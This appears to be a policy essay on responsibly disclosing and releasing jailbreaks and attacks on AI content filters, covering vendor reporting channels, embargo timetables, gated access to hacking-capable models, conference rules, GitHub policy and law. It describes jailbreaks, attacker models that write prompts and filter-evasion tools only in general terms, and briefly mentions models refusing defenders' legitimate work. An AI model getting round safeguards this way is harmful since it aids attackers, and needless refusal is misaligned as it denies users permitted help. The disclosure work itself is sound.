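A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce puts only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses in this category, namely those that involve dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks that could be used for such purposes. Before deciding whether to warn the developer about a behavioural flaw, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech or sexual grooming of minors, Transluce considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the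 developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

It makes sense to publish some flaws immediately and embargo others. If a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, parents need to know at once, and publication gives an attacker almost nothing. An embargo would mainly protect the company's reputation. If a prompt draws out instructions for a weapon, publishing the details would help attackers far more than the public.

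The split works less well for attack tools. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as flaws with a specific fix, although many have only a partial one. Taken literally, that condition would remove the right to advance notice for the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix. Transluce lists hate speech as a behavioural flaw, which makes sense when a model produces it unprompted, but a tool that gets abusive messages past a platform's filter has obvious malicious users. It would be better to apply Transluce's own question about secrecy to the tool's method and the finding separately. Users may benefit from hearing immediately that a filter misses 60% of abuse, but only the platform and abusers have much use for the code.

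### Where researchers can report

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among leading AI companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks admit only selected researchers and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever programmes they had for reporting flaws.

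Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. This seems slightly too strong in Anthropic's case, because its help pages have linked to a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. A form is better than a general email address, but a researcher who submits one still doesn't know when they may publish.

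Non-disclosure agreements address a real danger, because a leaked weapons jailbreak could do serious harm before anyone fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements cover too much. Without Anthropic's express consent, participants in its weapons bounty cannot discuss even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Someone whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and to tell governments and other affected companies. This would keep nearly all the protection, since an attacker gains little from a general description.

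Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, opened after the suspension of Fable 5, is considerably freer. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, and researchers may tell other affected vendors and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the bounty terms that Anthropic posts on HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, ask researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company confirms in writing. Read literally, these terms don't let researchers publish if Anthropic ignores their report, though Anthropic can publish a software bug if the maintainer ignores its report past the deadline. The company could fix this by applying its own 30- and 45-day limits to the reports it receives, so that researchers could then publish at least the finding, if not the method.

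Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme and relies on the reporting buttons inside its products because it thinks jailbreaks need long-term work. A bounty programme works best when each report leads to a definite repair, and the growth in duplicate reports shows how quickly such a programme can become overloaded. This is a fair reason not to pay for every clever prompt, but it doesn't justify having no way to report a universal jailbreak, because Google could watch for misuse and block close variants while it works on a better fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could only complain about a particular answer, not describe a method. Google's form for legal complaints expressly doesn't guarantee any action.

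Even a well-connected organisation can have trouble getting companies to act on its reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. They also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports for fear that a written record will later help someone sue them. That is plausible, but they offer no case in which a company ignored a jailbreak report for this reason, and having too few staff to handle reports would also explain the lack of reply.

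Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The survey covers what the systems officially offer, but not how often anyone replies or how long repairs take, which a researcher choosing a channel would most want to know.

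Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter can also download the report and send it privately, without FLARE-AI storing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool because it feeds reports into CERT/CC's process, but point out that it depends on companies choosing to take part. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and co-authors, had already called in 2025 for standard reports, shared reporting infrastructure, and disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further, with an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, tell every affected company at once, and publish how long each company took to respond.

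Poor reporting channels may partly explain why Lent and colleagues found no coordinated disclosure in the 80 papers they reviewed. They can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the papers also didn't discuss ethics, which requires no cooperation from a vendor. 36% of the papers had no usable code, which could reflect caution about misuse or the usual neglect of research code. The sample leaves out the preprints, blog posts and social media threads where many jailbreaks first appear, and it ends before the newest reporting channels opened. The study is good evidence that disclosure was not yet a habit among academic authors in this field, but not that this is still true.

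### From the first report to the publication date

A researcher who has broken one model can find out which others the attack affects by trying a few harmless requests on them. They should do this before signing any agreement that might stop them from warning other companies. Project Zero reports only to whoever has to write the fix, because sharing reports more widely has led to leaks and slower patches. That rule is too narrow for an attack that works on several companies' models, since each company has to repair its own filter. Transluce may also tell other affected developers and the platforms that host their models. A sensible compromise is to send the full report on the same day to every company whose system the attack has beaten, and to send a short warning to those whose systems it might beat.

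The report should let the vendor repeat the result without asking questions. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the reporter accessed it, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. The same model can behave differently on a company's website and inside another firm's product because the filters around it differ. The report should also include varied examples and a count of failed attempts.

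Careless reports use up goodwill. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic's project and checked 34 of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 19 weren't vulnerabilities. A vendor that receives many invalid jailbreak reports will take longer to read the next one.

A general safety inbox may have many readers, so the researcher should begin with redacted answers and send the rest once a named person offers a secure way to receive them. Images of child sexual abuse must never go into a report, since possessing or sending them is usually a crime. Only one of the 12 systems surveyed by Longpre and colleagues had guidance for reporters on this. Transluce withholds some of its attack inputs so it can later check whether the developer has repaired the weakness or only blocked the examples it received.

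In the first message, the researcher should also give the publication date and describe what will be published. A vendor that learns of the deadline later may see it as a threat. For a hosted filter, 30 to 60 days seems reasonable, with a short extension if the vendor can show what it is doing and when it will finish. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* allowed at least six weeks. A platform that has to replace a fingerprinting method across many services will need longer.

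Researchers who worry that someone else will claim the discovery during the embargo can publish a hash of their report, as Anthropic does for each of its own findings. A hash is a short code computed from the text that nobody can practically turn back into the text. When the details come out, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Researchers should add some random characters to the report before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short text and check the guess against the hash.

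When a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details at once, reasoning that a flaw the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. This is a good test of whether the vendor means what it says, and it suits a minor jailbreak. Publishing the details of a dangerous one could harm the public because of the vendor's mistake, so the researcher can instead publish the vendor's refusal to fix it and the attack's success rate while keeping the method private.

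A developer that doesn't reply is harder to deal with, because the researcher can't tell whether anyone has read the report. When Anthropic reports a flaw in other people's software and gets no answer, it goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes when the deadline passes. Transluce may skip advance notice for developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy or that retaliate against researchers. That seems right for behavioural flaws, but publishing a dangerous jailbreak without notice would put the developer's users at risk, however badly the developer had behaved. The timetable below is for a serious jailbreak of a hosted model, and combines Anthropic's 15 days with Transluce's 60.

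| Day | If the vendor answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send the report and the publication date to every company affected | The same |
| 15 | Agree on what the vendor will do, and send further examples if it needs them | Ask CERT/CC or another coordinator to make contact |
| 45 | Test the repair with the inputs held back | Send the vendor and the coordinator a draft of the public warning |
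| 60 | Publish the finding, with success rates before and after the repair | Publish the warning, with the affected systems and the dates of each attempt at contact, but no method |

Barton-Cooper took roughly the approach recommended in the last entry. Ten months after he sent his report to SpaceXAI, he and Gleave said publicly that the company had not responded, but they did not publish the jailbreak.

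## Choosing how much to release, and to whom

When the embargo ends, the team still has to decide what to publish and who should get the rest. Conference rules on sharing code may narrow the choice but seldom settle it. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much the team releases.

| Option | What an attacker must still supply | What a defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing public | The idea that the filter can fail, and everything after it | Any warning, unless the team reports privately |
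| The finding alone | A method | The means to test their own filter |
| A paper with the inputs removed | Working inputs, and usually code | Examples to train a filter on |
| Code without inputs | Inputs, or the skill and computing time to make them | A ready-made test |
| Material on request | A convincing request | Time, and the material itself if nobody answers |
| Access for checked users | A false identity, or somebody else's account | Access, if they can't pass the check |
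| Release together with a defence | A target that hasn't adopted the defence | Little, if the defence suits their system |
| Full release | A target | Time to prepare |

### Where each option can fail

Keeping the attack secret fails if somebody else finds it, and it leaves customers relying on a filter that the team knows is weak. Secrecy may be acceptable for a few weeks while a vendor works on a fix, but it is hard to justify for much longer, because even a short warning would let customers add a check of their own.

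If the team publishes only the finding, the vendor can dispute it and readers cannot judge who is right. The team can avoid this by letting an independent tester repeat the attack and publish a confirmation.

Removing the inputs from a paper helps only if they were hard to produce. Even then, AI agents like those in *Jailbreak Foundry* may be able to rebuild the attack from its description. A team can check this before publication by asking someone who hasn't seen the code to build the attack from the draft. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes such a test with human engineers. The team should now also run the test with a coding agent, since attackers have those too, and cut details from the draft if the agent succeeds.

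Whether attack code is safe to publish without its prompts depends on what the code does. A program that only sends prompts to a model and scores the answers gives an attacker very little without them, but a program that writes its own prompts can replace the missing ones. *ADVERSA* withholds the prompts that worked, on the grounds that they could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. But its list of released material includes the attacking model that wrote them, as well as the conversation logs, which the paper elsewhere describes as containing the attacker's prompts. Anyone with the model can produce more prompts, and unless the logs were edited, anyone can read the original ones there.

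The harm from this is probably small. The attacks succeeded in only 4 of 15 conversations, and the author trained the attacking model in about ten hours on a single processor, so a capable attacker could train a similar one. Still, a team that withholds one part of its work should check that others can't recover it from the rest of the release.

Sharing on request fails when nobody can judge the requests. *ADVERSA* offers the full material to researchers who ask for it, and summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers". The paper doesn't explain how one person working without an institution would verify anybody. A university email address shows where someone works or studies, but not what they will do with a file or who they will pass it to. Honest researchers can also be left without the material if the author changes jobs and stops answering requests.

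Publishing a defence with the attack lets vendors install it the same day. But the defence may stop only the published version of the attack and fail against attacks adapted to it, as happened with the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Someone other than the designer should therefore try to break the defence before release. The team should also keep the tool private until the main vendors have the defence running.

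Full release cannot be undone, so it suits tools that add little for attackers. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) published the code, dataset and a demonstration of an attack that uses altered images to plant chosen words in a model's answers. The attack targets answers in general rather than a content filter. The planted content appeared at least loosely in 50 of 6,615 tests, and word for word in only two. Liu and Lao report about 300 downloads of the dataset in its first month.

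A full release is easy to defend because the success rate is so low and Liu and Lao combined two methods that were already public. But that rate measures only how often the attack achieved the researchers' goal. By their automatic measure, the images changed the model's answer in 66.4% of the tests, so the release would be much more useful to someone who only wanted to spoil the answers.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

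Staged release in AI began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It wrote more convincing text than earlier models, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. So the company first published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

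Between these steps, OpenAI watched online forums for people planning to misuse the model and asked outside researchers to study it. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of its text on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use without other evidence.

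Outsiders were building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release one, then changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had built using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. From then on, OpenAI was holding back something that people could get elsewhere. The staged release therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months, although OpenAI took nearly nine to release the full model.

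While releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI found people discussing misuse but little sign that they could carry it out, and in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It concluded that coordinating releases among developers was difficult but possible, and offered GPT-2 as a test case for more powerful models. Critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger and made its results harder to check. The lack of visible misuse fits either view, because the staged release may have prevented misuse or there may have been little to prevent. Monitoring public forums also wouldn't reveal a government using the model secretly.

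An attack tool usually has no smaller version to release first, but a team can still publish the finding, then the method, then the code. Unless the team decides beforehand what would make it stop, this is just a slow full release. After publishing a general description of a jailbreak, for example, it could ask the vendor how many people have tried something similar, and hold back the method if the number rises sharply. It should also watch for equivalent tools published by others, because once one is available, withholding the rest protects very little.

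### Who can use Mythos 5 and Astra

AI companies now run large-scale restricted releases of models that are good at hacking. They face a similar problem to people who publish attacks on content filters, because the version with the fewest safeguards is the most useful to both security testers and criminals.

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5 to organisations it had already picked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that everyone with access to the earlier Mythos Preview could upgrade, and promised a programme that others could apply to. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that this programme now has three tiers and has absorbed Project Glasswing. The newest version is also available only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

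The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The last column gives results that Help Net Security reports for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each of ten multistage cyber operations five times under each setting.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Users allowed | Target for a decision | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| No special access | – | – | – | – | 0 of 50 |
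| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | Proof of past testing work or qualifications, background checks, company-controlled devices | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government | 25 | None | Not reported |

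Most of the added danger comes with Red Team Access, where the model completed 68% of the attempts, compared with 8% under Defense Access, so it makes sense to put the stricter checks there. The test doesn't measure how often the safeguards hinder honest defenders, because every task was some kind of attack. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

The checks mainly establish who an applicant is and what work they have done. Applicants only have to attest that they have security measures such as background checks. Anthropic therefore also relies on controls after admission. It normally records what users do so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

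OpenAI first gave the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI now runs two access tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they prove their identity and use a physical security key, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards in that tier. Only approved organisations in Daybreak Red get a version of Astra that refuses less.

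OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access to Astra's cyber functions through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. Its help page still describes that as work in progress, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the same restriction. A staged release can stop at an early stage without anyone announcing it. A team that promises wider access later should therefore set a date for deciding whether to grant it.

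These companies can watch how the model is used and cut people off, because it stays on machines that they or their partners control. A research team loses that control if it shares a file, but it can keep some of it by holding on to its attack tool and testing other people's filters for them. Similarly, Anthropic lets an approved security firm use its models on a customer's behalf, provided that the customer receives only reviewed results and never prompts the model. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

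Testing filters for others takes staff time, and the team has to confirm that whoever asks really runs the filter, or it could tell an attacker which filters are weak. But for a dangerous tool and a few dozen vendors, this is probably the best way to help defenders without giving anyone a copy.

### How restriction breaks down

A tool can spread beyond its approved users once they have copies. Cobalt Strike's makers sold it to professional security testers and checked buyers before granting a licence, but criminals cracked the copy protection, and ransomware gangs came to use pirated versions routinely.

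In 2023 Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra, and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations, won a US court order against servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and internet companies took 593 of them offline within the week. Fortra later reported seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies in use than two years earlier. That is consistent with the decline seen in Mandiant's investigations, though some gangs had moved to other tools.

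No research team could organise a similar campaign against misuse of a jailbreak generator. The Cobalt Strike campaign needed courts, police forces and a very large software company, and it came years after criminals had adopted the tool. It also relied on attackers having to run servers on the internet, where investigators can look for them. A program that writes jailbreaks can run on somebody's own computer, and only the vendor whose model it attacks is likely to notice.

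Unauthorized users can get into hosted models too. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small group from a private online forum who reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They then used it regularly, though apparently not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Access controls have to cover the suppliers and contractors of everyone admitted, as well as the applicants themselves.

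When a published paper has enough detail to rebuild the tool, restricting the code mostly affects honest people. They ask for permission and wait, while attackers have a coding agent rebuild the tool from the paper. A team in this position should either publish less detail in the paper or stop restricting the code.

Demand can also overwhelm whoever does the checking. Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because so many organisations have applied. Three academics who also teach would find it much harder to keep up, and they have no access to background checks. A small team should release only to recipients it can identify without an investigation, such as the safety staff of affected vendors, government testing institutes and laboratories it already knows.

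### Who gets left out

That advice favours people with connections, which is an obvious drawback. The companies face the same complaint. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before there was a formal programme. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had access. Axios observes that defenders, who used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

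Formal rules have made the process more open but still favour institutions. An individual can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red, however good their record. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation alone. If a small firm lacks this or similar proof, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about the firm's services and evidence of recent work. Nationality matters as well. On 30 June 2026, after some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad.

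Selective access also lets the companies earn money from powerful models while keeping those models away from criminals, as Axios points out. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The companies therefore have a reason to trust customers who spend more over those who spend less. OpenAI says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access, and neither news report shows that anyone bought it. But outsiders can't check whether spending affects these decisions, because the companies don't publish whom they turn down.

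Supporters of gated access can reply that the alternative for most defenders is a model that refuses to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders need strong tools before attackers can use AI on a large scale.

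The lower tiers are also fairly broad. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave priority to essential infrastructure, safety testers and the maintainers of critical open-source software. The company has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, some of which should reach people who could not otherwise pay.

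The objection that restricting access is unfair is strongest for moderately dangerous tools. Restricting these deprives many honest users of something useful and hinders few attackers, since attackers could manage without them. If a tool would let a novice do serious damage, restricting access is better than releasing it openly, even if some people are wrongly excluded, especially if they can have their filters tested instead. A research team can reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria for access, counting a record of responsible reports as equal to a university post, and setting a date to review the restriction. It should also offer test results to small platforms and to companies in countries without an AI institute, which may need them most and are the least likely to know whom to ask.

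### Matching the release to the attack

The right form of release depends mainly on how much the attack would add to what attackers can already do, how easily a stranger could rebuild it from the paper, and whether a fix is in place. The team can use its severity assessment to judge the added capability, and can test how easy the attack is to rebuild by having a coding agent try it from the paper. A fix counts as in place only if it runs on most of the affected systems and stops new variants as well as the original attack. By this standard, an attack on an open-weight model usually has no fix.

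Two kinds of attack need stricter treatment than their measured gain suggests. A tool that gets known images of child sexual abuse past a fingerprint check belongs with the most serious attacks. A moderate jailbreak should go one level higher if it is likely to keep working on the vendor's next, stronger model.

The table applies only after the affected vendors have had private notice and the embargo has ended. "Checked users" means people whom the team can verify. If it can't verify anyone, the team should keep the code private and test filters on request. The team should repeat the assessment every few months, since a later fix or a rival's publication can move an attack to a different row.

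| Added for attackers | Rebuilding from the paper | Fix in place? | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Easy or hard | Yes or no | Full release |
| A moderate amount | Easy | Yes | Full release, together with the defence |
| A moderate amount | Easy | No | The finding first; a paper with the inputs removed if vendors make no progress |
| A moderate amount | Hard | Yes | A full paper with the defence; the code some months later if the fix holds |
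| A moderate amount | Hard | No | A paper with the inputs removed; code for checked users |
| A great deal | Easy | Yes | The finding and the defence; the method only after outsiders have failed to beat the fix |
| A great deal | Easy | No | The finding alone, in general terms |
| A great deal | Hard | Yes | A paper with the inputs removed; code for checked users |
| A great deal | Hard | No | A paper from which outsiders have tried and failed to rebuild the attack; no code |

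## Meeting the rules of conferences, hosting sites and the law

A conference may require a team to release code it wants to withhold, a hosting site may take down code the team has chosen to share, and in some countries giving the tool to the wrong person is a crime. Legislators wrote the relevant laws mostly with computer break-ins and copy protection in mind, so how they apply to content filters is often unclear.

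### What conferences ask of attack papers

USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences on computer security, accepts jailbreak papers if they are relevant to systems security more broadly. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the August 2027 meeting requires every paper to have an "Open Science" appendix that lists the code, data and models behind its results and how to get them, or explains why the authors can't provide them. An appendix on ethics is now optional but strongly encouraged. Reviewers still assess the ethics of each paper, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

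The call also recommends the conference's 2026 ethics guidelines, which are much more specific. Under them, USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability to whoever is responsible as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if the authors have not done this before submission, unless they make a convincing case that waiting was better for the public. Authors must name the people they told and describe the outcome. If they broke a service's terms of use, they should at least have weighed the risks first. The 2027 call presents the guidelines as a resource, so it isn't clear whether the rule on early reporting still binds authors, but ignoring it would be unwise.

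The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology, and authors who submit to them fill in a checklist on responsible research. They all have to answer whether the paper discusses potential risks. ACL Rolling Review, which handles the submissions, asks authors to consider misuse, and its examples of mitigation include gated release and publishing defences along with attacks. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklists now appear with accepted papers, and a misleading answer can get a paper rejected without review. An answer can be as short as "Section 5", which is the full answer on risks in the checklist for *A Survey of Peer Review Process, Evaluation, and the Future* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The checklist has no question about whether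 the authors told the vendor, which may be one reason Lent and colleagues found no reported disclosure.

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, ask less about disclosure.

| Venue | Ethics and disclosure | Code | Reasons for withholding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Ethics appendix encouraged; the 2026 guidelines expect a report to the vendor before submission | Expected with the paper, and public on acceptance | Licences, "adversarial risk" or harm to people studied, explained in the appendix |
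| ACL conferences | Mandatory answer on potential risks | Optional | None needed |
| NeurIPS | Checklist on wider impacts and on safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse | Encouraged, but necessary if the code is the main contribution | A short explanation |
| ICML | Statement on the paper's wider impact | Encouraged | None needed |

ICML allows a stock impact statement saying that no consequences need highlighting. An attack paper should instead include a statement that describes its possible consequences. Longpre and colleagues, for example, acknowledge in their impact statement that collecting flaw reports in one place could create a target for attackers.

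Other venues have similar expectations. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, expects authors to provide defences or other mitigations if their new attack might help malicious people. The sample paper for ACM CCS, another of the four leading security conferences, adopts the 2026 USENIX guidelines.

### When sharing conflicts with limiting harm

For its 2026 meeting, USENIX Security threatened in its *Ethics and open science policy* to immediately reject any paper whose authors didn't share their material publicly and permanently, even if the paper had been conditionally accepted. Taken literally, this would have forced authors whose attack hadn't been fixed to either publish the tool or withdraw the paper.

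The call for papers that year did let authors withhold material to keep attackers from using a method before defences were in place. For 2027, USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason, without mentioning defences. The old wording implied that authors would release the material eventually. The new wording suits filters better, since a complete fix may never come, but it also lets authors withhold code indefinitely without explaining what would lead them to release it. A good appendix would name a condition for release, such as a fix that outsiders have tried and failed to defeat.

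Authors who keep material from the public should still show it to the reviewers if they can. USENIX keeps the files confidential and lets only the assigned reviewers see them. Reviewers can then check the result without anyone publishing the tool, which seems a good compromise for most attacks. But USENIX's examples of valid reasons for not submitting material at all are non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints, and do not include danger. If a jailbreak draws out instructions for a weapon, the team should ask the chairs whether they would accept redacted answers and confirmation by an independent tester.

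The conference calendar leaves plenty of time for an embargo. If USENIX Security accepts a paper submitted on 26 January 2027, the paper will come out on 11 August, 197 days later. Authors whose papers are accepted in the earlier round can ask the conference to hold them until the same day. But authors may post a preprint during review, which would reveal the attack months earlier.

Conferences don't give reviewers a formula for weighing openness against harm. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. At three of the conferences, reviewers flag a difficult paper, and one or two members of an ethics committee question the authors and make a recommendation. The committee can't reject papers, so the chairs decide, and they sometimes publish a paper with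 a statement on its ethics attached. The fourth conference, ACM CCS, leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

The ACL's process is similar. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers and editors to justify flagging a paper. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tell ethics reviewers to suggest a remedy for each problem, though the ACL Ethics Committee's *ethical review recommendations* add that ordinary reviewers and chairs can still reject a paper over ethical concerns. *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* also tells ethics reviewers to apply the association's code of ethics, not national law, so acceptance is not evidence that publishing the tool is legal where its authors live.

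Requiring ethics sections doesn't guarantee better decisions. Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX Security made them mandatory in 2025, the first round had a rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because of missing sections. Some researchers they interviewed feared that too much regulation would lead people to have language models write their ethics sections. The requirement to report a flaw before submission is still worth keeping, because authors can't meet it with words alone.

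### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released emergency patches for flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that attackers were already exploiting. Eight days later, Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, used GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to publish code for an attack on Exchange. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours. GitHub acknowledged that such code had educational value but said this code broke its rules because it attacked a recently disclosed flaw that was being actively exploited.

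Many security researchers protested. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code that attacked its own product even though a patch was available. Others pointed out that GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins replied that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched and called the release reckless. He was probably right about the timing, given how long customers take to install patches. But GitHub had no clear rule for such cases, and the removal looked worse because its owner, Microsoft, had an interest in the decision.

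GitHub proposed new rules in April, invited public comments and adopted a revised version in June. The current policy explicitly allows dual-use material and research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and GitHub assumes that people post it with good intentions. But it forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance by delivering malware.

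In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular copy of a tool to disrupt an attack that uses the site to distribute it. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in. Removal is a last resort, restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the owner can appeal. GitHub also recommends that owners describe the potential harm and provide a contact for complaints. Under these rules, the Exchange code would probably have stayed up unless attackers were downloading it directly from GitHub during their attacks.

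GitHub's policy is even more lenient towards tools that defeat content filters. It defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or loss of data, and getting abuse past a moderation classifier usually causes none of these. GitHub's other rules still apply to the files' contents, so it may accept a program that generates new inputs but not a folder of abusive examples.

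Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, bans code designed to damage or break into computers, as well as harassment and sexual content involving minors. Unlike GitHub, it has no detailed policy permitting dual-use security research, so an author depends more on the moderators' judgement. But it does let owners restrict a model or dataset to people whose requests they approve by hand, which makes it more convenient than GitHub for sharing a tool with users the owner has vetted.

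### Testing, bypassing and supplying

Testing a filter, breaking a technical protection and supplying a tool are separate acts in law. A researcher may be allowed to attack a filter and still commit an offence by giving the tool to someone else.

| Act | Law | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally getting into a computer without authorization, or going beyond it |
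| Breaking a technical protection | Section 1201 of US copyright law | No intent to infringe copyright; it is a crime only if wilful and for financial gain |
| Supplying a tool | Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act | Intending that someone will use it for computer misuse, or believing that this is likely |
| Supplying a tool | Section 202c of the German criminal code | Intent to prepare unlawful access to data or its interception, with a program made for that purpose |

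In the United States, ordinary jailbreak testing is probably not a computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. Someone who sends forbidden prompts through their own account seems to be doing the latter. But the Court didn't decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. A researcher who reaches another customer's data, or opens new accounts after a ban, takes a larger risk.

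In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases over good-faith security research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) cautions that this policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. Researchers who break a company's terms of service can lose their accounts even if they have committed no crime. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans.

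Section 1201 prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it declined to recommend one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It thought the research valuable but didn't find enough evidence that section 1201 was the obstacle. Much of the difficulty came from account bans and companies' terms, which an exemption couldn't change, and it wasn't clear that prompting a model bypassed any protection covered by the law. This reasoning is fairly encouraging for people who only write prompts, but it doesn't settle whether they violate section 1201.

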